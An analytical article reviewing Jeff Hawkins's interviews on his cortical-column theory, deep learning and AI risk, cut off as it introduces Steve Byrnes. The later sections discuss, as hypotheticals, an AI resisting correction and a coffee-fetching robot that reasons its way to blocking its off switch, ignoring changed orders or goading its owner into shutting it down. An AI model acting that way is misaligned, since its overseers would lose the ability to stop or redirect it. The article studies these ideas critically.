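# Jeff Hawkins's podcast interviews since A Thousand Brains: what he said about intelligence, deep learning and AI risk

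## Which interviews did Hawkins give, and what theory did he explain in them?

Jeff Hawkins is an American engineer and entrepreneur who has spent the second half of his career working on a theory of how the brain produces intelligence and arguing for building machines that work the same way. He studied electrical engineering at Cornell, founded Palm Computing in 1992 and later co-founded Handspring. The Computer History Museum's *Jeff Hawkins* credits his PalmPilot with launching the handheld computer industry and his Treo with setting the pattern for the smartphone.

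Tales from the Synapse, a podcast series about neuroscience, traces Hawkins's interest in the brain to a 1979 article by Francis Crick in Scientific American. In the interview *Jeff Hawkins*, he told Guy Kawasaki that when he applied to MIT's AI laboratory as a graduate student, the professors dismissed the brain as a messy computer that was not worth studying. He went back to industry. In 2002 he founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, now at Berkeley, and in 2005 he co-founded the company Numenta to reverse-engineer the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain.

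Jeff Hawkins published *A Thousand Brains* in March 2021. The first part of the book covers a theory of the neocortex, the second machine intelligence and the third the future of humanity. In 2024 he created the non-profit Thousand Brains Project, which is turning the theory into open-source software.

Several interviewers used terms from AI safety in their questions to Hawkins. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The alignment problem is how to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which excludes any disaster that people could recover from. Hawkins relies on this distinction when he grants that people could use intelligent machines to do harm but denies that the machines threaten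 humanity's existence.

### The interviews

Hawkins gave most of the interviews in the nine months after the book came out. The first was for the venture capital firm a16z, *The Theory of a Thousand Brains* (Hawkins, Pande and Winarsky, 2021). He then spoke to Michael Shermer for Skeptic's *A Thousand Brains* and Ginger Campbell for Brain Science's *Jeff Hawkins describes a new theory of Intelligence*. Cody Kommers interviewed him for Cognitive Revolution's *Jeff Hawkins on Tackling the Big Problems* (2021). That summer he discussed AI risk with Sam Harris in *The Future of Intelligence* (2021) and on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins*. The panel on Machine Learning Street Talk's *Jeff Hawkins (Thousand Brains Theory)* (2021) included the AI researcher Connor Leahy. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, moderated Talks at Google's *Jeff Hawkins & Subutai Ahmad* (2021),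 with Hawkins and a Numenta colleague.

Numenta's vice-president of marketing, Christy Maver, also interviewed Hawkins in a series on the company's own podcast, *A Thousand Brains by Jeff Hawkins*. The series is a fair source for his views but not a good place to look for objections to them.

Hawkins gave a second set of interviews alongside the Thousand Brains Project. He talked to the neuroscientist David Eagleman, and then to Daniel Faggella for The Trajectory episode *Jeff Hawkins*, part of a series on what kinds of intelligence might deserve to succeed humanity. He and Viviane Clay, whose team writes the project's software, appeared on The Jim Rutt Show in *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*. He then appeared on Baratunde Thurston's Life with Machines in the March 2025 episode *AI Isn't Intelligent*.

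| Date | Host and programme | Main subject | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2021 | Vijay Pande and Hanne Winarsky, a16z | The theory and future machines | Audio |
| 3 April 2021 | Michael Shermer, Skeptic | The brain, AGI, alien intelligence | Audio |
| 23 April 2021 | Ginger Campbell, Brain Science | The theory | Audio; transcript for sale |
| 11 May 2021 | Cody Kommers, Cognitive Revolution | Career and the book's origins | Audio, 86 minutes |
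| 2021 | Christy Maver, Numenta On Intelligence | The book, part by part | Audio |
| 9 July 2021 | Sam Harris | The theory, alignment, existential risk | Audio; second half for subscribers |
| 8 August 2021 | Lex Fridman Podcast | The theory, AI risk, humanity's future | Audio; unofficial automatic transcript |
| 3 September 2021 | Machine Learning Street Talk | The theory and machine learning | Video, 155 minutes |
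| 16 November 2021 | Peter Norvig, Talks at Google | The theory applied to machine learning | Video |
| Undated | Kawasaki | The brain, AI risk, belief | Full transcript |
| Undated, about 2022 | Tales from the Synapse | Career and the book | Audio |
| 30 September 2024 | David Eagleman | The theory | Audio |
| After 13 September 2024 | Daniel Faggella, The Trajectory | An AGI that preserves knowledge | Audio |
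| February 2025 | The Jim Rutt Show | The theory and its software | Rough transcript |
| March 2025 | Baratunde Thurston, Life with Machines | Why today's AI is not intelligent | Video |

Thurston's is the latest interview found, and the last with Hawkins as the guest on the podcast list that the Thousand Brains Project keeps on its forum. Subutai Ahmad was the guest from Numenta on Microsoft Research's *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (2026). So Hawkins's views in these interviews predate the AI models of 2026.

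Brain Inspired's *Jeff Hawkins* (2018) aired on 8 November 2018, more than two years before *A Thousand Brains* was published, so it was not a response to the book's critics, though people sometimes cite the podcast as a place where he defended the book. No later episode with him has surfaced.

Kommers, an admirer of Hawkins, warned listeners in his notes that the conversation "gets a bit heated toward the end" and called it a healthy difference of opinion. He did not say what the disagreement was about.

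The written records vary a lot in quality. The Fridman transcript is machine-made and runs both men's words together without naming the speakers. The Jim Rutt Show calls its transcript rough, notes that neither guest has revised it and asks readers to check with the show before quoting. In places, that transcript has "critical column" where Clay plainly meant "cortical column".

### The neocortex and its columns

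Hawkins began his interview with Kawasaki by describing the brain's anatomy. The human neocortex is about the size of a dinner napkin, is two and a half millimetres thick, and makes up about 70% of the brain's volume. He calls it the organ of intelligence because people use it to see, speak and think. He calls the structures underneath it the "old brain", which handles breathing, eating, sex and emotion. The neocortex doesn't control any muscle directly and has to act through the old brain. For instance, a person can decide to hold their breath, but the old brain takes over once oxygen runs short. Hawkins bases much of his case about AI on this division, because he thinks engineers can copy the neocortex and leave out the old brain's drives.

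In Hawkins's theory, the job of the neocortex is to build a model of the world. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that intelligence is the ability to learn such a model, and that creatures with more sophisticated models are smarter. He compared the brain's model to an architect's model of a house, which lets someone work out the view from a window or the walk from the garage to the pool before the house is built. The brain also constantly makes small predictions from its model. If a water bottle feels hot when he expected it to be cool, or the cap turns the wrong way, the surprise shows that the model needs correcting.

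Most neuroscientists would accept some version of that, but Hawkins's claim about the number of models is unusual. He divides the neocortex into about 150,000 cortical columns, each roughly the size of a grain of rice and containing something like 50,000 to 100,000 neurons, and he holds that every column is a complete modelling system. When Kawasaki asked why the book's title stops at a thousand, Hawkins admitted that the choice was partly marketing. He also argued that only some columns learn about any given object, so the number of separate models of a coffee cup would be in the thousands.

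### One finger on a coffee cup

Hawkins's standard example is a cup, which he discussed at length on The Jim Rutt Show. When a person touches a cup with one fingertip, eyes shut, one column receives signals from a small patch of skin, which is a bit like looking at the world through a straw. A smooth curve under the finger could belong to a cup, a bottle or a lamp.

To learn more, the column needs the fingertip's location relative to the cup. It therefore needs a reference frame, a way of recording where one thing is relative to another, as X, Y and Z axes do. When the finger moves, the column updates the location and stores what the finger feels there, such as a rim or a handle. After enough movements, the column has learned the cup's three-dimensional shape, even though its patch of skin touches only a tiny part of the surface at a time.

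From then on, the column can use the finger's current location and direction of movement to predict what the finger will feel next. If the rim has a chip in it, the prediction fails, and the person's attention shifts immediately to the chip.

Hawkins draws on research on navigation to explain how neurons could hold a reference frame. In and around the hippocampus, an older structure involved in memory, place cells fire when an animal is at a particular spot in a particular environment, while grid cells act more like a background coordinate system that stays the same when objects are moved. Numenta's researchers guessed that evolution had reused these kinds of cells throughout the neocortex, and Hawkins says that other laboratories have since found equivalent cells everywhere they have looked in the cortex. This prediction is the most testable part of the theory, but finding such cells would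 not by itself show that each column uses them to learn whole objects.

Identifying a cup with one finger is slow. When a whole hand closes around it, many columns receive different fragments of sensory input at once, and each forms its own candidates for what the object might be. Long-range connections between the columns narrow these candidates to the one that fits all the fragments, a process Hawkins calls voting. Columns that receive input from the eyes also take part. The result is a single perception of a cup, and Hawkins told Fridman that people are conscious only of this result, not of the activity inside each column.

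Hawkins also uses voting to answer an old objection to his claim that perception depends on movement. Vision researchers used to reply that people can recognise a picture flashed too briefly for their eyes to move. He now answers that people need movement to learn an object, but can then recognise it in a flash because thousands of trained columns vote together on what it is.

The theory also differs from the textbook account of vision, in which the first visual area of the cortex, V1, detects small features such as edges, and later areas assemble them into objects. Hawkins thinks that columns in V1 already learn complete objects, within limits, and that the connections between areas mainly record how objects are made up of other objects.

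Rutt raised a harder case, the experiment in which people count basketball passes and about half fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. If wrong predictions draw attention, people should notice the gorilla. Hawkins replied that the counting task keeps people's eyes on the ball, and that the brain ignores most of the rest of the visual field. He expected that their eyes never go to the gorilla, though neither he nor Rutt knew whether anyone had checked with an eye tracker. His answer is plausible, but it creates a problem for the theory. By his own account, light from the gorilla reaches the eye, so something must stop the columns that receive it from drawing attention to the gorilla, and voting alone doesn't explain what.

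### From cups to concepts

Hawkins applies the same mechanism to abstract thought, so thinking, in his view, is movement through a space of ideas. Rutt said he could accept the borrowing of grid cells but struggled to see how all knowledge could be stored in geometric form, and he asked about the syntax of language. Hawkins made the question harder by adding democracy and mathematics. In his easiest example, history, people can arrange events on a map or along a timeline, and either one serves as a reference frame. In mathematics, he suggested, concepts occupy locations and operations are movements between them, so a mathematician who applies a familiar transform has a good idea of where it will lead.

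Clay said that syntax already looks like a reference frame, because it specifies where words belong relative to one another. She said a word gets its meaning from its links to the models that a person has learned through sight, sound and touch.

Hawkins acknowledged that this part of the theory is unfinished and that he and his colleagues have only pieces of the answer. He is confident in it because the regions of neocortex that handle abstract thought look almost identical to those that handle vision and touch. He infers that they work the same way and treats the details as something to fill in later. The examples from history and mathematics illustrate the idea but don't test it, so the case for it depends almost entirely on the anatomy.

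### Does the whole neocortex run one algorithm?

That argument goes back to the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the late 1970s he pointed out that different regions of the neocortex do different jobs with very similar circuitry, and proposed that the human neocortex grew large by repeatedly copying one basic unit. Hawkins told Kawasaki that many scientists resisted the idea, and Mountcastle spent a good part of his life collecting evidence for it.

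The best-known evidence for Mountcastle's proposal comes from rewired brains. Hawkins cited an experiment on ferrets, evidently Mriganka Sur's, in which researchers rerouted the animals' sensory pathways and cortex that normally processes sound learned to process visual input. Rutt pointed out that something similar happens naturally in blind people, whose visual cortex often takes on touch or hearing. Both findings show that a patch of cortex can learn to handle an unfamiliar kind of input, as one would expect from Mountcastle's proposal. Neither shows that the shared algorithm consists of models in reference frames, which is Numenta's addition to the proposal.

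Hawkins sounded more certain in some interviews than in others. He told Kawasaki that a scientist can't prove such a hypothesis, only build up support for it. With Rutt he treated it as settled, though he conceded that some people still can't believe it. Rutt's impression, from his reading rather than a survey, was that most neuroscientists probably accept a weaker form of it than Hawkins does. Hawkins didn't dispute this, and answered that there is always a grey area because evolution adjusts the common circuit from place to place. The usual counterexample is V1, which has extra layers in monkeys and humans that dogs, cats and rats lack. Those animals see well, so he thought the extra layers can't be essential to seeing, and that it makes sense to understand the common part first and return to the variations later.

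This research strategy is hard to fault, but it helps Hawkins less with abstract thought, where he needs the strong form of the claim. For vision, he can point to animals that see without the extra layers. No other animal does algebra or speaks in sentences, so nobody can use the same comparison to test whether local variations make language and mathematics possible. Hawkins himself told Fridman that language is to some degree built into the human brain.

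## What did he say about deep learning and the way to AGI?

Hawkins judges AI systems by how closely they resemble the cortex as he understands it, and he has judged all of them inadequate. He told Harris in July 2021 that AI systems at the time were pattern classifiers and weren't intelligent. Engineers build such systems with deep learning. They show a many-layered artificial neural network huge numbers of examples and adjust its connections slightly after each mistake. A network trained on enough labelled photographs can name the object in a new one.

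For Hawkins, intelligence requires a model of how things behave, so naming an object isn't enough. A network that only labels a picture "bottle" can't predict what will happen when someone turns the cap. Numenta devoted an episode of its own podcast to the same argument.

### What an intelligent machine would need

Hawkins concludes from the Thousand Brains theory that an intelligent machine should learn by moving, store what it learns in reference frames and contain many models that vote. Interviewers found the requirement to move the hardest to accept. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins gave the example of a new house, which people learn by walking through it, opening doors and seeing what is on the left and the right. They learn a new phone app in much the same way, by touching things and moving them around.

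Harris objected that a mind could reason without a body. Hawkins conceded that the movement could be virtual, and a month later he gave Fridman the example of a system on the internet that moves by following links. But he maintained that any system has to move through a world, even a purely conceptual one, to discover its structure.

This answers Harris, but it also makes the requirement much easier to meet. Passively absorbing a fixed collection of text isn't enough, but a program that chooses which page to open, reads it and then chooses again arguably meets the requirement, whatever kind of network it uses.

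On The Jim Rutt Show in 2025, Clay gave a more technical reason why she thinks deep learning is poorly suited to learning by exploring. The method relies on each training example being independent of the one before, so engineers shuffle a large dataset and show it to the network many times. People can't shuffle their own experience, and what they see next depends on which door they open, which in turn depends on what they have already learned.

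A network can also forget old material when engineers train it only on new material, because the training can overwrite the connections that held the old. Hawkins said that a person who learns to use a new tool doesn't forget all the others, and that a machine built on his principles wouldn't either. He said it would also need far less data and power.

Rutt suggested a test of this. An AI system would get as much data as a 17-year-old of slightly below average intelligence who has sat in cars and watched traffic but never driven. After two weeks of practice, it would have to drive without being a menace. Clay agreed that deep networks weren't the answer, and said her one-year-old son could imitate an action after watching it once. Rutt's test is a good one for Hawkins's claim because it fixes the amount of data, so a car that drives well after millions of recorded miles wouldn't pass.

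In 2021 Hawkins didn't expect the remaining work to take long. He told Fridman that some engineering problems were left, but that his team understood the principles well enough to lay out a roadmap and didn't need another few decades to think about them. He also predicted that robotics and AI would merge, because the algorithms that control a robot well would be the ones the cortex uses to learn.

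### Sparse codes and their capacity

The panel on Machine Learning Street Talk discussed the engineering in more detail. One of its main topics was sparse representations, in which only a few of the available neurons are active at once. Hawkins later told Rutt that a layer of cells in one column might typically have 5,000 neurons, of which about 2%, or 100, are active at any moment, and that those 100 together stand for whatever the column is representing.

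There are roughly 10^211 ways to choose 100 neurons out of 5,000, so a column won't run out of codes. Two random codes share only about two neurons, so a few misfiring neurons are very unlikely to turn the code for a cup into the code for a lamp.

The panel also asked whether such a system might run out of capacity. That depends on more than the number of possible codes, because a column often has to represent several candidates at once. On the Microsoft Research podcast in March 2026, Subutai Ahmad, Numenta's chief technology officer, said he thinks the brain does this by activating the codes for all the candidates together.

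With Hawkins's numbers, ten random codes together activate about 900 of the 5,000 cells, and an unrelated code has a negligible chance of falling entirely within those 900. With 200 codes, about 98% of the cells are active, and roughly one unrelated code in six would appear to be present when it isn't. If the codes were dense, with half the cells active in each, ten codes would activate almost every cell. Sparse codes can therefore represent many possibilities at once, though not an unlimited number. How many objects a column can learn is a separate question, which depends on its connections as well as its codes.

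Sparse codes also helped Hawkins answer an objection from Rutt, who brought up "Jennifer Aniston neurons", single cells that seem to respond to one celebrity. If each cell stands for one person, Hawkins's account of many cells and many models looks wrong. He replied that such a cell often responds to Aniston but not always, and that it also responds to other things the researchers haven't shown it. This fits the arithmetic of sparse codes, because a cell that takes part in 2% of codes will respond, on average, to one picture in fifty. A researcher who shows it fifty celebrities could easily conclude that it recognises only one.

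The panel also discussed what artificial networks lack. Part of Numenta's answer is sparsity. Ahmad estimated that about 1% of the brain's neurons are active at any moment and about 1% of the possible connections between them exist, so only around one part in 10,000 of the full network is in use. Nicolò Fusi, a Microsoft researcher on the same podcast, complained that many modern AI models do as much computation to predict "dog" after "the" as to give the final answer to a very complicated maths question.

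Engineers can make a deep network sparse without accepting the rest of Hawkins's theory. Numenta has done so, and the notes to the Machine Learning Street Talk episode link to a company paper whose title claims a fifty-fold speed-up. Reference frames are a bigger difference between his theory and deep learning. Hawkins told Rutt that, as far as he knew, no version of deep learning stored knowledge that way.

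### His view after ChatGPT

Hawkins didn't change his mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a year after most of these interviews. In *‘AI will not destroy humanity’*, an undated interview for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, Sima asked him whether ChatGPT was really AI, and he said no. He argued that chatbots learn only the statistics of text and can only play back text based on what people have written. Without being able to move and interact with the world, he said, ChatGPT would "forever be limited in what it can do."

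Numenta published what appears to be the same interview on its own site, as a question-and-answer. *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*, a thread on the Thousand Brains Project's forum, reproduces a passage from Numenta's version that matches the Jiemian text almost word for word. In that passage, Hawkins says he isn't against limited forms of AI such as ChatGPT, and that Numenta has developed technology to run language models more cheaply and with less energy. That technology gave the company a commercial interest in the models' success. The person who started the thread remembered him saying that language models would never lead to AGI because they use so much energy, but nobody there could find the remark. His recorded objection is about what the models understand.

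He also told Sima that the recent advances came mostly from training on very large datasets, not from fundamentally new algorithms. Fusi's account gives this some support. He thinks older kinds of network could also have learned from language data, and that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, succeeded largely because it runs efficiently on modern hardware.

Hawkins's phrase "the statistics of text" is a less convincing way to distinguish language models from the brain. Engineers train a language model by having it predict the next word and adjusting it according to how wrong it was. Fusi agreed when Doug Burger, who hosted the Microsoft podcast, pointed out that this resembles Ahmad's account of the cortex, in which the brain corrects its model when a prediction fails.

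Hawkins's columns predict what a finger or an eye will sense after a movement, while a language model predicts words. The disagreement is over how much a system can learn about the world from words alone. Fusi said that a model knows a cup will fall if an arm knocks it off a table, because it has read so much about falling cups. Hawkins would say that the model has learned only what people write about cups.

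Hawkins's conversation with Eagleman in September 2024 was mainly about neuroscience. When he spoke to Thurston in March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, he was as blunt about deep learning as he had been with Harris. According to Life with Machines' summary of the episode, he argued that deep learning is "just fancy pattern matching" and that true intelligence will come only once people work out how the brain produces it. He still expected machines built on that understanding to surpass human intelligence eventually.

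### What Monty could do

By then, Hawkins's alternative was Monty, the Thousand Brains Project's software. Clay's team had started writing it at Numenta about three years before the Rutt interview, and released the code in November 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. The team had about seven people.

In Monty, a software component called a learning module corresponds to a cortical column. Another component, the sensor module, translates data from a camera or a touch sensor into a common format. Any sensor can therefore feed any learning module, and in principle that includes sensors people don't have, such as ultrasound. The learning modules use the same format to vote, so five touch sensors identify an object faster than one.

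Clay said that Monty learns an object very quickly, either by moving a touch sensor once around the whole object or from 14 camera views at different angles. It can then recognise the object from a new viewpoint, even when the sensor data are noisy and it samples points that it never touched or saw in training. The team had also tried it on some real-world data. Fourteen views is very little training by deep learning standards, but Clay didn't tell Rutt how often Monty recognised objects correctly, or how a deep network did on the same objects.

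Monty could sense objects but not do much with them, and it had no way to represent how an object behaves. Hawkins's example was a stapler, which opens, closes and changes shape but is still the same stapler. He said he had been working on this problem the week before, three and a half years after he told Fridman that the roadmap was ready.

His hopes for the finished system depend on solving it. He imagined robots building a habitat on Mars, far from any source of new training data. A robot without a screwdriver might notice that part of a nail clipper had the right shape and try that. Hawkins said the robot would expect part of an unfamiliar object to behave like a familiar part, as people do when they see something that looks like a hinge. He said the software couldn't do this yet.

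Rutt asked for a demonstration, suggesting that if Monty was on its way to being a general learner, it might learn to play Atari video games by watching them, much faster than deep learning. Clay answered that the balls in those games move, so Monty would first need to represent behaviour. The team was instead looking at ultrasound scanning, where the software could tell an untrained person in a remote place how to move the probe and what the image showed.

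Hawkins then questioned whether demonstrations mattered so much. He compared the project to the work of Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who set out the principles of computing in the 1930s and 1940s, when there was almost nothing practical to show for it. He had used the same comparison in his 2021 interview with Fridman to argue that nobody can foresee all the uses of a general principle, but with Rutt he used it to explain why the project had little to show.

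The comparison with Turing makes the theory look better supported than it is. Turing proved in 1936 that a single machine, given the right instructions, could do the work of every other machine of its kind, so no one had to build it to show he was right. Hawkins has no such proof that a large number of cortical columns together produce general intelligence. The main way to find out is to build the system and see what it can do.

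Hawkins also drew confidence from an earlier forecast. Early in his career he told conferences that billions of people would own handheld computers, and his head of marketing asked him to stop because he sounded like an idiot. He told Rutt that he understood the future of AI as well as he had understood that of mobile computing. He was right about handheld computers, but that forecast was about what people would buy, so it is weak evidence for his views on how the cortex works. Rutt shared his doubts about language models, so nobody in the conversation argued for deep learning.

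### Deep learning by late 2026

Deep learning has since produced results that are hard to reconcile with some of what Hawkins said. In July 2025, four months after the Thurston interview, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. By late 2026, deep learning systems had also proved open mathematical conjectures and could carry out long software tasks.

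The mathematics results contradict Hawkins's claim that these systems can only play back what people have written, because the Olympiad problems were new and the models had no published solutions to copy. Hawkins also told Rutt that deep learning is great when people have a lot of data, already know what the answer should be and want to automate the work. Work on an open conjecture doesn't fit that description well, because nobody knows the answer in advance.

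The same results are a problem for his account of abstract thought. He used mathematics as an example of movement through reference frames, and he told Sima that reference frames explain why people can solve problems in novel ways. Either the networks developed something equivalent to reference frames during training, without anyone designing it in, or original mathematics doesn't require them. Either way, engineers didn't have to copy the cortex to build systems that can do original mathematics.

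Hawkins could answer that many systems in 2026 do more than chat. They work as agents that open files, run programs, look at the results and decide what to try next. That fits the virtual movement he described to Fridman, and he could fairly say that the models improved once they began to act. But engineers added this ability with deep learning, which he had told Rutt wouldn't lead to AGI.

His doubts hold up better on open-ended research, where these systems still fall short. Hawkins predicted that they would stay limited because they lack movement and reference frames, but their weakness at research doesn't show that either of these is the cause.

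His criticism of deep learning has weakened least on continual learning. Ahmad made the company's case on the Microsoft Research podcast, where Burger recalled an example from Hawkins's first book. A man repairs an uneven step on his basement stairs and nearly falls the next time he goes down, because his brain still expects the old height. By the fourth time, he doesn't notice the change. Ahmad said the brain makes such changes without disturbing everything else it knows, and that today's AI models are very different in this respect.

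He cited a study of adult mice in which about 30% of the connections in one part of the brain disappeared every four days and new ones took their place. The strong connections survived while the weak ones came and went. Ahmad interprets this turnover as the brain constantly trying out things that might be worth remembering. He said an AI model that changed so much so often would "go bananas."

A language model can learn from new information while it stays in the context, the text the model is working from. But this doesn't change the network's connections, which engineers normally fix before anyone uses the model. The mathematical and software results don't bear on this criticism. They also don't bear on Hawkins's claim about physical skill, because a system can prove a theorem or rewrite a program without handling a stapler.

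## Can a machine be intelligent without wanting anything?

Hawkins also uses his division of the brain into neocortex and old brain to argue that intelligent machines won't threaten human survival. The argument has hardly changed since 2021 and comes down to five steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world.
2. A model of the world has no desires, any more than a map does.
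3. People's desires come from the old brain, which evolved to keep animals alive and reproducing.
4. Engineers can copy the neocortex and leave the old brain out.
5. So an intelligent machine won't form goals that conflict with people's goals unless somebody puts them there.

### The map argument

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2021, Hawkins said that a map has no intentions. People can use one to solve problems, but it does nothing by itself until someone puts it inside something that acts. He also denied that intelligence produces the desire to live. He said that the hummingbird in his backyard cares about its offspring, and that every living thing in some sense tries to survive.

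He had made the same case to Sam Harris a month earlier and made it again on The Jim Rutt Show in 2025. He told Rutt that a map isn't dangerous just because raiders could use it to find a town and burn it down. His team wasn't copying the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and aggression, and didn't want to. He thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* is a standard statement of the case for existential risk from AI, was badly wrong on this point.

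Like Hawkins, Bostrom holds that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. This alarms Bostrom because a machine's intelligence doesn't ensure that its goals are good. Hawkins is reassured, since he thinks intelligence alone gives a machine no goals at all.

Rutt mostly agreed with Hawkins. He said people confuse intelligence with consciousness, and he called AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, highly intelligent but probably not conscious at all. He saw no reason to expect a machine to have a will of its own unless someone designed it in. But AlphaGo also shows how little a machine needs to pursue a goal. It picks the moves most likely to win, even though it has no old brain and presumably feels nothing about winning.

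### The argument with Harris

Harris, a writer who trained as a neuroscientist, doubted that reason and emotion are as separate as Hawkins's argument requires. Someone checking a proof feels doubt when a step looks wrong and satisfaction when it works, and those feelings guide the work. If reasoning depends on such feelings, engineers can't copy the cortex and drop everything else. This is a problem for a machine that can't evaluate its own thoughts, but it doesn't show that the machine would need fear, hunger or a wish to live, since it could mark a step as doubtful without any of them.

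Harris and Hawkins also discussed the "illusory truth effect", people's tendency to judge a statement truer because they have encountered it before. Harris suggested that understanding a statement may already involve believing it. If so, the cortex records information less neutrally than a map does. A machine with this weakness would be gullible, which could make it unsafe in other ways, but believing something false would not make it want anything.

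Harris's other objections were about superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but Harris argued that they would have to get a superintelligence right on the first try, because a machine with the wrong goals might not let anyone correct it. Hawkins answers in *A Thousand Brains* that a machine would need control of most of the world's communications, production and transport to defeat every attempt to stop it, and that people already take care not to give anyone that much power. This shifts the argument from the nature of intelligence to how careful people will be.

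Harris also argued that more possible minds are misaligned with human interests than aligned with them. This alone proves little. Most ways of putting car parts together don't produce a working car, but engineers make good cars because they don't assemble the parts at random.

The free part of Harris's recording stops soon after the disagreement begins. An undated post on the Datadoodle newsletter, *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, gives a second-hand account of the rest. According to the post, Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers wouldn't understand what was going on inside them, and that such complexity must create countless ways to stumble into danger. Hawkins replied that there was a risk, but not an existential one, because the machines would have only the brain that people gave them. He said that people could put bad things into computers,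 just as they could make bad cars, "But we don't do that."

The post argues that this isn't reassuring, because it describes a norm and norms can break down. Hawkins did tell Harris that he worried about the subject a lot and didn't want to do something stupid.

A month later, Hawkins described the debate to Fridman. When Harris used the word "intuition", Hawkins said he stopped at once and thought, "that's the cause of the problem." His main complaint was that Harris was imagining an unknown machine and filling in what he didn't know with human or animal drives. Hawkins said he was talking about something he was building and understood completely, or at least well enough.

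Knowing how a machine works is better than having an intuition about it, but Hawkins's research covers only one part of the machine, how columns learn models. In 2025 he told Rutt that someone has to assign the tasks and goals, that this is somewhat independent of the technology his team is building, and that people have to be careful about it. Both sides agree that the part he understands best has no goals of its own. Harris was worried about the finished machine, including its goals, and Hawkins had no detailed design for that.

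Fridman raised another doubt about relying on the mechanism. He said engineers understood how Twitter's early recommendation algorithm worked, but couldn't tell from that how it would affect society once millions of people used it. Hawkins agreed that nobody can predict every use of a technology, but said some things are still impossible. For example, a computer can't add a register, one of the small storage units inside its processor, whatever software it runs. That is true of the hardware, but a new plan is more like a new program, and a computer can run programs its designer never thought of.

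### Agency, mortality and a car that disobeys

Fridman also suggested that a machine might need some of what Hawkins wants to leave out. He mentioned the Stoics, who meditated on their own deaths, and Ernest Becker, an anthropologist who wrote about the fear of death. Knowing that time is limited gives people urgency, which helps them reach their goals. Perhaps a machine would also make better sense of the world if it saw itself as a conscious being that would one day cease to exist.

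Hawkins answered that people learn how to think about death, but the desire to live comes from their DNA. He said an artificial cortex would understand the world, but that understanding wouldn't make it want to go on living. He accepted that such a machine could be conscious, but said consciousness wouldn't give it desires either.

He then conceded that one could argue an artificial neocortex won't be useful until someone gives it some agency or motivation. A smart car, for instance, would have to know what matters in driving, and it wouldn't work that out for itself. But he saw no chance that the car would one day tire of driving and decide to do something else.

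Fridman, who has studied how pedestrians and cars interact, thought that driving might take more than that. A pedestrian who looks at a car and then looks away is trusting the driver not to kill them, and a car that always gave way would get nowhere in Manhattan. Hawkins replied that people learn these customs, which differ from city to city, and that a machine could learn them too, much as he could study apes and learn something about their culture. This answer is reasonable, but it means the machine would have a good model of people, including when they are likely to step in and stop it.

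Hawkins also said that any intelligent system needs some idea of dangers and of things it shouldn't do, and that engineers will have to build this in. His own car obeys him until it detects that he is about to hit something, then overrides him and brakes. He claims that when machines disobey, it will be because an engineer designed them to, not because they came up with purposes of their own.

### The discussion on Machine Learning Street Talk

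Hawkins discussed AGI risk with Tim Scarfe, Keith Duggar and Connor Leahy for about 15 minutes of the September 2021 episode of Machine Learning Street Talk. The timed chapter titles show what they discussed, but not who took which side. They began with five minutes on the alignment problem, followed by shorter chapters on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain and on artificial evolution. The title of the last chapter begins "yes we need to think on and develop adequate control systems". If they did reach that conclusion, it fits what Hawkins had told Fridman about safeguards.

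The wrap-up after the interview included a four-minute recap of AGI risk, followed by a chapter titled "Ought did evolve from Is, humans are the proof". The title points to a possible objection to the map argument, which is that evolution has no purposes yet produced creatures that do. Hawkins had an answer to this in the Fridman interview, where he said that nothing evolves unless it replicates itself, and that intelligence doesn't require replication.

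### A robot that fetches coffee

A machine can acquire a goal that nobody gave it even without evolution. Stuart Russell, Norvig's co-author on the AI textbook, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch a coffee. Suppose the robot has a good model of the world and picks the plan most likely to get the coffee. It succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off on the way.

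If the robot leaves its off switch alone, its chance of success is 90% of 95%, or 85.5%. Suppose that blocking the switch first takes a little time and lowers the 95% to 94%. The robot can then no longer be stopped, so its overall chance is 94%, and it blocks the switch. Its program contains no wish to survive and nothing like fear, but the robot can't fetch coffee if it is turned off.

Staying switched on is in this case an instrumental goal, which a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, is usually credited with observing that many different final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones, such as staying on and keeping one's goals unchanged.

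The map argument doesn't resolve this. It shows that a world model alone won't resist being switched off, but the robot also has a task, and by Hawkins's own account a useful machine needs both. A better model makes the problem worse, because a robot has to know it has an off switch before it can plan to stop people from using it.

Hawkins even wants his machines to form instrumental goals. His Mars robot would try a nail clipper in place of a missing screwdriver, though no engineer had told it to. A robot that can work out what a task requires would also work out that it has to stay switched on.

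In the book, Hawkins asks why anyone would design a machine that accepts a first request and then ignores all later ones. The coffee robot could behave this way without anyone designing it to. If its owner changes the order to tea, the robot evaluates the new order by its existing goal of getting coffee, and obeying would prevent it from achieving that goal.

Designers could remove the robot's reason to block its off switch by giving it a score of 100% whenever its owner switches it off. But it would score only about 95% if it set out for the coffee, so its best plan would be to annoy its owner into switching it off. If the designers set the score for being switched off at exactly 95%, the robot would be indifferent between being switched off and going for the coffee. This works because the designers know all the numbers in this example, which they wouldn't for a robot building a habitat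 on Mars.

The coffee robot example shows only that a machine can come into conflict with people without anyone giving it a bad motive. It doesn't show that the robot is an existential threat. Hawkins's point about resources supports his view here, because the owner of a robot that blocks its switch can still pull out the battery. How much damage a machine could do depends on its abilities and on what people have connected it to.

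### What would replace the old brain?

Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AGI safety researcher (Brain Inspired, *Steve Byrnes*, 2022), is a useful critic of Hawkins because he accepts most of the theory. He thinks that the cortex runs a general learning algorithm, that engineers could copy it, and that its goals come from elsewhere in the brain. He still thinks a machine built this way could cause a catastrophe.

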